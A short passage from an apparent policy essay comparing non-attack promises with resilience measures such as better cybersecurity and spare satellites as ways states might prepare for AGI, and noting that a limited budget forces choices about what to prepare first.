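Promises not to attack also suffer from the commitment problem, since either side could break them when it most wanted to attack. Resilience does not depend on trust in the same way. Frelinger and Mueller's approach also relies less than Mazarr's on a forecast of slow progress. Much of what it requires, such as better cybersecurity and spare communications satellites, would be useful even if AGI never came.

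A government with a limited budget would have to decide what to prepare first. It could leave some software until the threat was clearer, but it would have to start on satellites, factories and submarines before it knew whether it needed them.
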